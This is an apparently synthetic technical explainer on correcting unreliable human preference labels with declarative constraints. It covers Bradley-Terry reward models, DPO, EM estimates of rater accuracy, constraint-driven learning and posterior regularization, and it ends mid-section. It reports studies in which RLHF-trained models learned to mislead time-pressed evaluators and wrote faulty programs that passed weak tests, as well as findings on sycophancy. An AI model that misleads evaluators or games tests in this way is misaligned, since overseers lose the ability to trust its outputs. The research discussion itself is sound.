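# Using declarative constraints to correct flawed human preference labels

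## Human preference labels, their errors, and rules that can be checked

Companies train language models partly on preference labels, each of which records a human rater's judgment about which of two responses is better. These labels are useful for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, where nobody can write down in advance what a good response looks like. They are less dependable on matters of fact, because a rater who does not know the answer or has no time to look it up may choose the response that reads better.

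A computer program can catch some errors that raters miss by looking up a date, running code, or counting the words in a response that had to stay under a hundred. A declarative constraint is a condition that a correct response must satisfy, written separately from the model, and a check is a procedure that tests whether a response satisfies it. Since at least 2007, researchers in language processing have designed training methods that use such constraints when labels are scarce or unreliable. Anyone who applies these methods to preference labels has to decide what to do when a check and a rater disagree. One option is to override the label by replacing or reversing it. Another is to reweight by changing how much the label, the rater, or a whole source of labels counts in training.

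### From a choice to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, sampling responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Lambert, this training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers now combine it with training on verifiable rewards, where a check computes the score.

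To collect a label, a developer shows a rater a prompt and two responses, often from different models, and asks which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested verifying this with recent sources. The user preferred the second answer, and looking up the president would have led to the same choice.

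Suppose a prompt asks when the Titanic sank. Response A is a fluent, confident paragraph about the ship and its passengers that gives the date as 15 April 1913. Response B reads, in full, "It sank on 15 April 1912." The rater picks A, even though B has the right date.

To learn from this label, developers need a formula that connects the reward model's scores to the rater's choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

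P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so preference labels cannot show whether a response is good in absolute terms.

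Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss to minimize for a single label is −log P. With the scores above, the label "A is better" has a loss of 0.31 and pushes the score difference further towards A with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to "B is better". The reversed label would push towards B with a strength of 0.73. Reweighting the original label to zero removes the push of 0.27 towards A, while overriding it with the reversed label also adds the push of 0.73 towards B. Overriding a label therefore corrects more than reweighting it when the change is justified, but does more damage when the change is mistaken.

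In the reinforcement learning step, developers do not simply maximize the score. The reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard against it can drift towards responses that exploit its flaws. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this step:

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions over responses are, with zero meaning they are equal. τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution to this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). If the Titanic answer with the wrong year scores 1 point higher than the correct one and τ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by about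 7.4. The penalty limits how far a label error can move the model, but it doesn't correct the error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same relation in reverse and trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a score, it uses how much more likely the model in training is to write a response than the reference model is. For a prompt x with preferred response A and rejected response B, the standard loss, which Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, also use, is

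loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ),

where β plays the role of τ. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score inside it, so a wrong label enters DPO in the same way that it enters a reward model.

### The true preference as a hidden variable

The true preference for a pair of responses is the label that a careful rater following the labelling instructions would give. Nobody observes it, so statisticians treat it as a hidden variable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) takes this view of human labelling in general and models each label as a noisy reading of the true one. Developers can use expectation-maximization (EM) to estimate both the true preferences and how often each rater is mistaken. EM starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating raters' error rates from the current estimate of the preferences and using those rates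 to calculate which response in each pair is probably better.

In this example, two raters label the same ten pairs and agree on seven. We assume that they err independently and that either response in a pair is equally likely to be better. Our starting guess is that the first rater is right 80% of the time and the second 60%.

The expectation step computes the posterior, the probability of each possible hidden label given the data. When the raters agree, their shared choice is right with probability (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86. When they disagree, the first rater is right with probability (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73. The maximization step averages these probabilities over the ten pairs to get new accuracies. The first rater's accuracy becomes (7 × 0.86 + 3 × 0.73) / 10 = 0.82, and the second's becomes (7 × 0.86 + 3 × 0.27) / 10 = 0.68. Repeating both steps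 until the estimates settle gives about 0.86 and 0.78.

The result in this example depends on the starting guess. If the guess had been 60% and 80%, EM would have ended with the second rater ahead by the same margin. Two raters' labels show how often they agree, but not who is right when they differ. A third rater or a check can break the tie. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters are misled by the same confident prose, the calculation will count their agreement as accuracy.

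### How raters err

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that confident prose misleads raters. They used hidden instructions to make several models write in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in 1,500 outputs. They told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then annotated 300 of the outputs themselves.

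The crowdworkers marked 2.2% of authoritative outputs as factually wrong, while the authors marked 24.6%. For cautious outputs, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers thus missed most of the errors in the authoritative outputs and wrongly rated that style as the more accurate of the two. The authors describe their annotations as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true rates, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to a few borderline cases.

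Training on human feedback can make such errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions. One of the reward models for the passage questions came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models and vote. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output.

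| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, human judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. When Wen and colleagues trained models against true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which suggests the reward signal caused the problem. The evaluators judged single outputs under time pressure, so the percentages do not apply directly to pairwise labels.

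Raters may also reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 response pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, and measured how well each feature predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances, and no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. In a second experiment, on 266 common misconceptions, five crowdworkers per pair chose between a correction and a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception, without using fact-checking tools. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

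These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer measurements show similar errors, but their size depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the Anthropic dataset again, along with two others, using an AI grader to score how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

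Much of this preference was reasonable. In the Anthropic data, the gap was 14.5 points where the user had made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Chatbot Arena voters showed a gap of 23.4 points on those invalid claims, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly the other way. These results qualify Sharma and colleagues' conclusion. A rule that penalized all agreement would reverse many sound labels, so a useful check has to test whether the user's claim is true.

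Results for citations are also mixed. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, they tested whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations raised a response's chances of being preferred (coefficient 0.29) only slightly more than irrelevant ones did (0.27). But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also reports that human judges penalize responses whose inline citations do not match the reference list. Some groups of raters evidently catch errors that others miss, which is a reason to estimate each source's reliability before correcting individual labels.

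### When a check contradicts a rater

A check contradicts a rater when the rater chose response A over response B, but A fails the check and B passes. If both responses pass or both fail, the check gives no reason to prefer either. For example, a response with one wrong date and a response with five both fail a pass-or-fail check, and telling them apart would require counting the errors.

A contradiction implies that B is better only where the labelling instructions put correctness first, and many do not. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave overall scores to use "whatever criteria you think are important", and Anthropic asked the crowdworkers who labelled its dataset to choose the more helpful response. Miroyan and colleagues say that they do not treat the preferred response as the objectively correct one. By contrast, the judging instructions for AI raters in *The Judge Can Debias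 Itself* (2026) make mathematical correctness the primary objective and add that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." Under that instruction, B is better if A fails the check and B passes it, provided that the check is right. A developer who overrides labels collected under open-ended instructions is changing what the labels were meant to measure. There may be good reasons to do so, but it is a decision about goals that the check cannot settle.

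How often contradictions occur depends on the data. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' choices between medical answers with the same clinicians' ratings of each answer, using about 5,200 pairs. The chosen answer had a lower accuracy score than the rejected one in only 2.1% of pairs. It scored no higher in 39.0%, so the two answers tied in roughly 37%. Checking choices against these scores would therefore find few contradictions and would be uninformative for the tied pairs. Contradictions may have been rarer because the same person gave both judgments.

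Elhassan and colleagues then reversed every preference where a clinician had preferred an answer but scored it lower on accuracy or harmlessness. When they refitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the models to the revised labels, several models changed places. The new ranking is not by itself evidence that the reversals were right, because reversing preferences to match the scores necessarily brings the ranking closer to those scores.

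Everyday conversations contain even fewer factual claims to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which were about recommendations, emotional matters or general questions. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

One of three possible causes of a contradiction is rater error. In the Titanic example, the rater may not have known the year and may have trusted the more confident paragraph. In that case, overriding the label is the right correction if the instructions put correctness first.

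The check may also be wrong. The Titanic struck the iceberg on 14 April and sank early the next morning. A check that relied on a record of the collision date would fail a response that correctly said 15 April, and would contradict a rater who had chosen it. A check can also pass a wrong response, which hides contradictions that should have appeared. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the training reward was a simple check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed not only those tests but also the ones evaluators wrote themselves.

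Finally, the rater may have valued something that the check does not measure. Perhaps the user wanted a paragraph for a school newsletter, and the rater judged that one wrong digit was easier to fix than a missing paragraph. This can happen even under strict instructions to put correctness first. If B had given the right date but invented the number of deaths, a careful rater could prefer A, and a check on dates would contradict that choice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, attributes many effects of style and length to tendencies in human judgment rather than to annotation errors. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses votes from the same site, notes that earlier work on Chatbot Arena could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

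If a disagreement can only come from an error by the rater or the check, the calculation from the two-rater example applies, with the check in place of one rater. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time and a check points to the better response 95% of the time. When they disagree, the check is right with probability (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.89. If the check is right only 75% of the time, this probability falls to 0.56, and overriding the label is little better than choosing at random. The calculation assumes that the rater and the check use the same standard for which response is better. If the rater valued something else, a more accurate check does not help, and the developer has to review the instructions or what the check covers.

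## Constraint-driven learning on citation records

Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, presented one of the first training methods built around declarative constraints, constraint-driven learning (CoDL). They trained a program to split a bibliographic citation into fields such as author, title and date, which is a simpler task than judging responses. They had few labelled citations, so they used rules to make up for the missing labels. They treated the labels they had as correct. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, revised the method and changed how it sets each rule's weight.

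### The task and the rules

The citation data consist of 500 references in which every word and punctuation mark is labelled with one of 13 fields, plus several thousand unlabelled references from papers on the internet. A second dataset contains Craigslist apartment advertisements, with fields such as rent, size and neighbourhood.

The model is a hidden Markov model (HMM) in which the hidden states are the fields of the words. It learns how likely one field is to follow another and how likely each word is to appear in a given field. Because it only links neighbouring fields, it cannot represent a rule about the whole citation, such as one forbidding two separate author fields.

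An HMM trained on 30 labelled citations made a typical mistake on Lars Ole Andersen's thesis, "Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language". It put "Program analysis and" in the author field and labelled "C" as the editor. Chang and colleagues wrote eleven rules to prevent such mistakes, including these:

- Each field is one unbroken run of words and appears at most once.
- A change of field must occur at a punctuation mark.
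- The citation starts with an author or an editor.
- Four digits starting with 19 or 20 are a date.
- Quotation marks appear only in titles.
- The words "pp." and "pages" belong to the page field.
- "CA", "Australia" and "NY" are locations.

The punctuation rule alone corrected the Andersen citation, without changing the HMM's probabilities. But the rules are only approximate, and some correct human labellings break them. A number starting with 19 can be a page number, for example.

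### Scoring a labelling

A constrained conditional model combines the learned model and the rules in one score. For a citation x and a candidate labelling y,

score(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖ dₖ(x, y).

The first sum is the feature score, with learned weights wᵢ and features φᵢ. For an HMM, it is the joint log probability of the words and labels. In the second sum, ρₖ is the penalty for breaking rule k, and dₖ measures how badly the labelling breaks it.

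Ideally, dₖ would be the smallest number of labels that have to change before the labelling satisfies the rule. This can be slow to compute, so Chang and colleagues go through the citation from left to right and count each label that breaks the rule given the labels before it. If four words with no punctuation between them have the labels author, author, date, date, the count for the punctuation rule is 1, although two labels would have to change. A yes-or-no measure would be even cruder, because a record that had broken a rule once could break it again without adding to the penalty.

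An HMM trained on a handful of citations might learn that unfamiliar capitalized words are usually names. In the invented citation "Ann Lee. Sorting in C. 1994.", it might then give "Sorting" a probability of 0.005 in an author field and 0.001 in a title. An author field might have a 0.8 chance of continuing to the next word, and a title 0.95. The table compares the correct labelling with one that makes "Sorting" part of the author's name, leaving out the terms that the two share.

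| | "Sorting" in the title (correct) | "Sorting" in the author field |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the word | ln 0.001 = −6.91 | ln 0.005 = −5.30 |
| Log probability of continuing the field | ln 0.95 = −0.05 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| Feature score | −6.96 | −5.52 |
| Violations of the punctuation rule | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty at 9.21 per violation | 0 | −9.21 |
| Total score | −6.96 | −14.73 |

Without the rule, the wrong labelling wins because the HMM gives it about 4.2 times the probability of the correct one. The rule reverses this by adding a penalty of 9.21, or −ln(0.0001), which Chang and colleagues used for every citation rule in 2007. With this penalty, a labelling with one violation wins only if the HMM makes it more than 10,000 times as probable as a labelling with none. For advertisements they used −ln(0.1), or 2.30, which lowers the threshold to 10 times. They chose these values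 on a separate development set.

Both penalties make the rules soft constraints. A hard constraint has an infinite penalty, so no feature score can outweigh a violation.

The rules could in principle go into the model as features, but to learn that each field appears only once, the model would need links between distant words and enough labelled citations to estimate a weight for every link, even though the designer already knows this rule. Keeping the rules separate also lets a developer add one to a trained model without retraining it. In 2007, Chang and colleagues deliberately did not learn the penalties from the labelled data, because they wanted the rules to shape the model "rather than allowing the data to brush it away".

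### The learning loop

CoDL starts from the small labelled set, called the seed, and a pool of 1,000 unlabelled records. The training runs as follows:

1. Fit an HMM to the seed, ignoring the rules, and keep a copy of this seed model.
2. For each unlabelled record, search for the labellings with the highest total score, including penalties. The usual fast algorithm for HMMs cannot handle rules that span a whole record, so the search reads from left to right and keeps only the most promising partial labellings.
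3. Keep the best K labellings of each record and treat them as equally good training examples.
4. Fit a new HMM to these examples.
5. Mix the two models: new weights = γ × seed weights + (1 − γ) × weights from step 4.
6. Return to step 2 with the mixed model and relabel every unlabelled record from scratch.

In 2007, Chang and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the 50 best labellings (K = 50), while the 2012 version keeps only the best one. The loop resembles expectation-maximization, except that it uses one or a few chosen labellings instead of the probabilities of all possible labellings. Chang and colleagues chose this approach because rules about a whole record make the full set of probabilities very hard to compute.

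The mixing step limits how far the model can drift from the human labels. In a 2007 comparison with 300 labelled citations and no rules, a loop without this step reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 80.7%, while a loop with it raised accuracy to 87.1%. The right amount of mixing is less clear. The reported γ was 0.1 in 2007, which gives most of the weight to the newly labelled records, but 0.9 in 2012, which gives most of it to the seed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that 0.9 is not the best value for very small seeds.

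### Accuracy with and without the rules

The table gives the 2012 results as the percentage of words and punctuation marks labelled correctly in 100 held-out records, averaged over five random choices of seed. In the second column of results, the rules affect only how the trained model labels new records. CoDL also uses them in the learning loop.

| Labelled records | HMM | HMM with rules | HMM with unlabelled data | CoDL |
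|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, 5 | 58.5 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 77.7 |
| Citations, 20 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 75.4 | 85.1 |
| Citations, 300 | 86.7 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 94.3 |
| Advertisements, 5 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 |
| Advertisements, 20 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| Advertisements, 100 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 82.0 |

With 20 labelled citations, CoDL came within two points of a plain HMM trained on 300. On advertisements, CoDL trained on 20 labelled examples beat the plain HMM trained on 100.

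The 2007 experiments tested the rules in training and on new records, separately and together. With five labelled citations, a model that used unlabelled data but no rules reached 63.6%. Using the rules only in training raised this to 71.0%, using them only on new records raised it to 72.5%, and doing both raised it to 77.8%. With 300 labelled citations, the figures were 87.1%, 88.2%, 93.4% and 93.5%, in the same order. With that many labels, training with the rules added almost nothing if they were also applied to the model's output.

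Part of the reason is that the HMM was too simple to learn the rules. Even when Chang and colleagues trained it on the test citations as well as the training ones, it labelled only 95.6% of the test words correctly, and applying the rules raised this to 99.2%. More capable models have less to gain. In *Learning Soft Linear Constraints with Application to Citation Field Extraction*, Anzaroot, Passos and colleagues (2014) added rules to a stronger model on a newer citation dataset, which raised its F1 score on whole fields from 94.44 to 95.39. F1 combines the share of predicted fields that are right with the share of true fields found.

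A few rules produced most of the improvement. With five labelled citations and unlabelled data, the punctuation rule alone raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2%, about half the gain from all the rules together. The date rule alone added 2.2 points. Accuracy was 0.03 points lower with the rule about opening fields and 0.12 points lower with the rule about technical reports, but these differences are too small to show that either rule did harm.

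### What happens to the human labels

CoDL never overrides a human label. The search in step 2 covers only unlabelled records, and the seed model comes from the human labels alone and stays the same in every round. If an annotator marked "1998" as a page number, the date rule does not change that label.

In the 2012 version, the human labels also determine how much each rule counts. Chang and colleagues calculate the share p of words in the seed at which the labels break a rule, then set the initial penalty to

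ρ = −ln( p / (1 − p) ).

One violation in 500 words gives a penalty of 6.2, and ten violations give 3.9. A disagreement between a label and a rule therefore weakens the rule and leaves the label unchanged. A rule that the seed never breaks gets an infinite penalty, and with only five citations, a rule could easily go unbroken by chance. Later rounds also update the penalties from the machine-labelled records, which will tend to strengthen the rules again because the search has already avoided violations in those records.

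This way of setting penalties assumes that the labels are more reliable than the rules, which often isn't true of preference labels on factual matters. Consider a check that identifies the better response 95% of the time. If the raters were always right, the check would disagree with them on 5% of pairs, and the same formula applied to pairs would give a penalty of 2.9. If the raters are right only 70% of the time and err independently of the check, disagreements rise to 32% and the penalty falls to 0.75. The raters' mistakes greatly reduce the check's influence even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Developers who wanted to set penalties this way would need some labels from more careful raters.

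The accuracy figures also measure agreement with the human labels, which may be wrong. If an annotator mislabelled a field in a test citation, a model that followed a correct rule there would lose points. Anzaroot and colleagues describe this older citation dataset as less consistently annotated than the one they used. The CoDL experiments show that rules can extend a small set of good labels to new records, but they do not test whether rules can correct bad labels.

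### When a rule is wrong

Soft penalties allow for some mistakes in the rules. With 100 labelled advertisements and no unlabelled data, Chang and colleagues found that hard rules raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.7%, while a soft penalty of 2.30 raised it to 80.6%. In the 2012 citation experiments, hard and soft rules performed about equally well with up to 20 labels. With 300 labels, soft rules scored 94.3% and hard rules 92.8%.

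The difference between soft and hard rules was larger, relative to the total gain, when Anzaroot and colleagues generated 628 rules automatically from templates. They first discarded candidates that the human labels broke too often compared with the model's predictions. They learned the penalties on a development set, raising a penalty when the human labelling satisfied a rule that the prediction broke and lowering it in the opposite case. About a third of the penalties fell to zero. The remaining soft rules raised the score to 95.39, whereas enforcing all 628 as hard rules gave only 94.60. One rule discouraged labelling both a title and a language in the same citation. This was wrong for a Russian article marked "In Russian", but because the rule was soft, it still allowed the correct labelling.

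Even with soft penalties, CoDL treats the labelling chosen by its search as certain when it trains the next model. Suppose ten unlabelled citations contain page ranges beginning with 1998, and the date rule raises the probability that "1998" is a date to 60% in each, leaving a 40% probability that it is a page number. If CoDL keeps only the best labelling, it counts ten dates and no page numbers. The refitted HMM then gives dates a higher probability in that position, and may repeat the mistake even without the rule. A method that kept the probabilities would count six dates and four page numbers, so later evidence could more easily correct the error.

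Keeping several labellings reduces this risk. Chang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 11101000 and a rule that all ones must come before all zeros. Changing a single digit gives either 11111000 or 11100000, and training on only one of them could bias the model. With five labelled citations, keeping 50 labellings instead of one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 77.8%, but with 20 labelled citations it made no difference. Since all 50 labellings count equally, poor ones have as much influence as good ones. If a wrong rule is imposed as a hard constraint, the correct labelling cannot be among them, however many are kept.

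Ganchev, Graça and colleagues describe CoDL as a "hard" approximation to posterior regularization, which keeps a full distribution over labellings. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, also kept the full distribution and used the same citation rules. Instead of setting penalties, the designer stated how often each rule should hold, such as 99% of the time, which they considered easier to judge. They reported 85.1% accuracy with 20 labelled citations, against 79.4% for CoDL. But their underlying model already reached 79.8% without rules or unlabelled data, compared with 70.1% for CoDL's HMM. CoDL's 79.4% also came from tests that did not apply the rules to new records; with the rules, it reached 86.1%. The comparison therefore does not show that keeping the full distribution caused the improvement.

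Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, made a more direct comparison by varying how strongly one method favours a single labelling over the full distribution of possible labellings. In matching English words to their French translations, with 10,000 sentence pairs, a close approximation to CoDL had an error rate of 14.8%, compared with 10.6% for the full distribution and 9.1% for an intermediate setting. But in extracting relations between people, places and organizations, where training began with labelled seed data, CoDL performed almost as well as the intermediate setting, which beat the full distribution.

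The quality of the starting model may explain part of the difference. In a separate part-of-speech tagging experiment without rules, Samdani and colleagues found that the full distribution worked best when training began with no labelled examples. When the starting model had been trained on just five or ten labelled examples, committing more strongly to the most likely labelling worked better.

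## Posterior regularization on tags and parse trees

Posterior regularization (PR) also brings declarative constraints into training, but it keeps a probability for every possible labelling, whereas CoDL keeps only one or a few. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) describes the method and tests it on four language tasks with few or no trusted labels. For one task, the researchers trained parsers on grammatical links copied from English translations. Many of these links were wrong, so this experiment most resembles the problem of flawed preference labels.

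### A constraint on an average

The paper explains PR using part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The model is a hidden Markov model, as in the citation experiments, and most or all of the sentences have no human tags. The designer knows that every sentence should contain at least one verb, but the model cannot represent this rule, just as it could not represent the rules about whole citations.

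PR therefore places the rule on the posterior instead of the model. For a sentence x, the posterior p(y|x) is the probability of each possible tagging y under the current model. A constraint feature φ(x, y) counts something in the tagging, and a bound b limits the average of that count. The acceptable distributions form the set

Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, y)] ≤ b },

where E_q is the average over taggings drawn from q. For the verb rule, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. Requiring φ to average at most −1 is the same as requiring at least one verb on average.

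Training then maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q ‖ p(y|x)).

Here θ is the model's parameters, and L(θ) is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the parameters make the observed words and any trusted tags more probable. The second term is the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the nearest distribution in Q. It is zero when the posterior satisfies the constraint and grows as the posterior moves away from Q. The best parameters explain the text well and come close to satisfying the constraint.

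### Finding the nearest acceptable distribution

A 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags per word has about 4 × 10²⁴ taggings, far too many to adjust one by one. But the nearest distribution in Q always has the form

q(y) = p(y|x) exp(−λ · φ(x, y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves only one unknown number λ for each constraint. Its value comes from the dual problem, which is to maximize

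−b · λ − log Z(λ), subject to λ ≥ 0.

The slope of this function is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which q still violates the constraint. An algorithm can therefore start at λ = 0 and raise λ until the violation disappears. If q satisfies the constraint at the start, λ stays at zero and the posterior doesn't change.

Suppose a sentence has three words, and the model gives them independent probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.6, below the required 1. Posterior regularization multiplies a tagging's probability by e^λ for each verb it contains, so the odds that any given word is a verb rise by the same factor. Setting λ to 0.5 gives 0.86 expected verbs, and setting it to 1 gives 1.17. The constraint is met exactly when λ is about 0.73, which multiplies the odds by 2.08.

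| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Expected verbs | Chance of no verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's posterior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% |
| After projection | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 28% |

The last column shows that a constraint satisfied in expectation can still be violated by individual taggings. After the projection, the sentence still has a 28% chance of having no verb. Taggings with two or three verbs, which have a combined probability of 25%, bring the average number of verbs back up to one. If a designer sets a bound for a whole corpus instead of a single sentence, one sentence can make up for another in the same way.

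Enforcing the rule outright would mean discarding the taggings without a verb and rescaling the rest, giving probabilities of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20. But the result would lose the chain structure of the original model, because the tag of each word would depend on whether a verb appears anywhere else in the sentence. A program could handle this rule by also tracking whether a verb has already appeared. For other rules, such as matching each word of a sentence to at most one word of its translation, no fast exact method is known. PR avoids this difficulty by requiring the rule to hold only on average. Because the number of verbs is a sum over words, the projected distribution q then keeps the chain structure, and the standard algorithms for HMMs work unchanged.

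Designers can also let a constraint miss its bound, either by allowing a total violation of up to ε or by penalizing each unit of violation by σ. Every ε has a σ that leads to the same parameters. For a single constraint, penalizing by σ caps λ at σ. With a cap of 0.5, the projection in the verb example would stop at 0.86 expected verbs, and the rule could multiply the odds of a verb by no more than 1.65. In PR, the designer chooses the bound and the slack, and the algorithm computes how strongly to apply the rule. In the 2007 version of CoDL, the designer set that strength directly, as a penalty.

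### Why the objective never decreases

PR trains the model with a modified form of expectation-maximization. It alternates between two steps, both of which maximize the same function,

F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p(y|x)).

1. Projection: keep the parameters θ fixed and choose the q in Q that is nearest to the model's posterior.
2. Fitting: keep q fixed and choose the parameters that best fit the text, counting each possible tagging in proportion to its probability under q.

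In the verb example, the fitting step counts the first word as 0.34 of a verb instead of 0.20. This shifts the parameters towards verbs, so the next projection usually makes a smaller correction.

J(θ) is the maximum of F over all q in Q, with the parameters fixed at θ. The fitting step cannot lower F, because keeping the old parameters is always an option. The next projection cannot lower it either, because the old q is still in Q. J therefore never decreases from one round to the next.

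This argument requires that at least one distribution satisfies all the constraints, and training can still end at a local maximum. It also does not guarantee accuracy. If the designer's rule is wrong, training can raise J by fitting the model more closely to that rule.

The projection guarantees that q satisfies the constraints on the training text, but the fitted model may not, especially on new text. Ganchev and colleagues found that the model usually came close if it was flexible enough. Developers can also project again when they use the model, which improved the alignment of words between sentences and their translations. They can weaken the constraints by multiplying the KL term by a number α between 0 and 1. The fitting step then uses a mixture of the projected and the original posterior.

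### A rule about word types

In their tagging experiment, Ganchev and colleagues used a different rule, that each word should have only a few possible tags. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, but never an adjective. Ordinary expectation-maximization tends to give every word most of the tags some of the time.

To measure this, they took the highest probability each tag reached at any occurrence of a word and added up these maximums. The sum is 1 if a word always has the same tag and close to 4 if it is clearly a different part of speech in four places. Giving a word a new tag therefore raises the sum only the first time. In an illustration with 15 occurrences of one word, the projection reduced the sum from just under 4 to a little over 1 by moving a few outlying occurrences to the tag that most of the others already had.

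The researchers trained taggers on unlabeled English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text. They matched each learned category to the true tag it coincided with most often. By this measure, PR made fewer errors in all three languages than both ordinary expectation-maximization and a Bayesian method. When each true tag could match only one category, PR still beat expectation-maximization but not always the Bayesian method, partly because PR spread nouns over four categories.

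### Noisy labels copied from English

The parsing experiment first appeared in *Dependency Grammar Induction via Bitext Projection Constraints* (Ganchev, Gillenwater and Taskar, 2009). A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to its parent, the word it depends on. In "She reads books", the parent of "books" is "reads". Training a parser normally takes many sentences that linguists have parsed by hand, which most languages lack. Translations are easier to find, so the researchers automatically parsed the English side of translated texts and copied the links to the other language. If "reads" corresponds to the Spanish "lee" and "books" to "libros", the copied link makes "lee" the parent of "libros".

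These links are noisy labels. The English parse may be wrong, the program that matches words may pair the wrong ones, and a loose translation may have a different structure. Ganchev and colleagues compared the copied links with the output of existing Bulgarian and Spanish parsers. The output matched 71.9% of the links in Bulgarian film subtitles and 64.4% in Spanish parliamentary proceedings. The links also covered only about half the words in each sentence.

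The researchers used the copied links to define a constraint instead of treating them as correct labels. In each sentence, the expected share of copied links that appear in the parse must be at least 90%, so if a sentence has ten copied links, the expected number in the parse must be at least nine. The constraint does not specify which links to keep, so the parser can drop one that fits badly with the rest of the sentence or with patterns in other sentences.

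As a baseline, they trained parsers on the same links as if they were correct. The baseline added the copied links to a tree in random order, skipping any that made a valid tree impossible, then chose random parents for the remaining words. The table shows the percentage of words with the correct parent after training on 10,000 sentences. The test sentences had at most ten words and came from collections that linguists had parsed. A discriminative parser models only the tree given the sentence, while a generative one also models the sentence. The last two columns show results with hand-written rules added, two for Bulgarian and three for Spanish.

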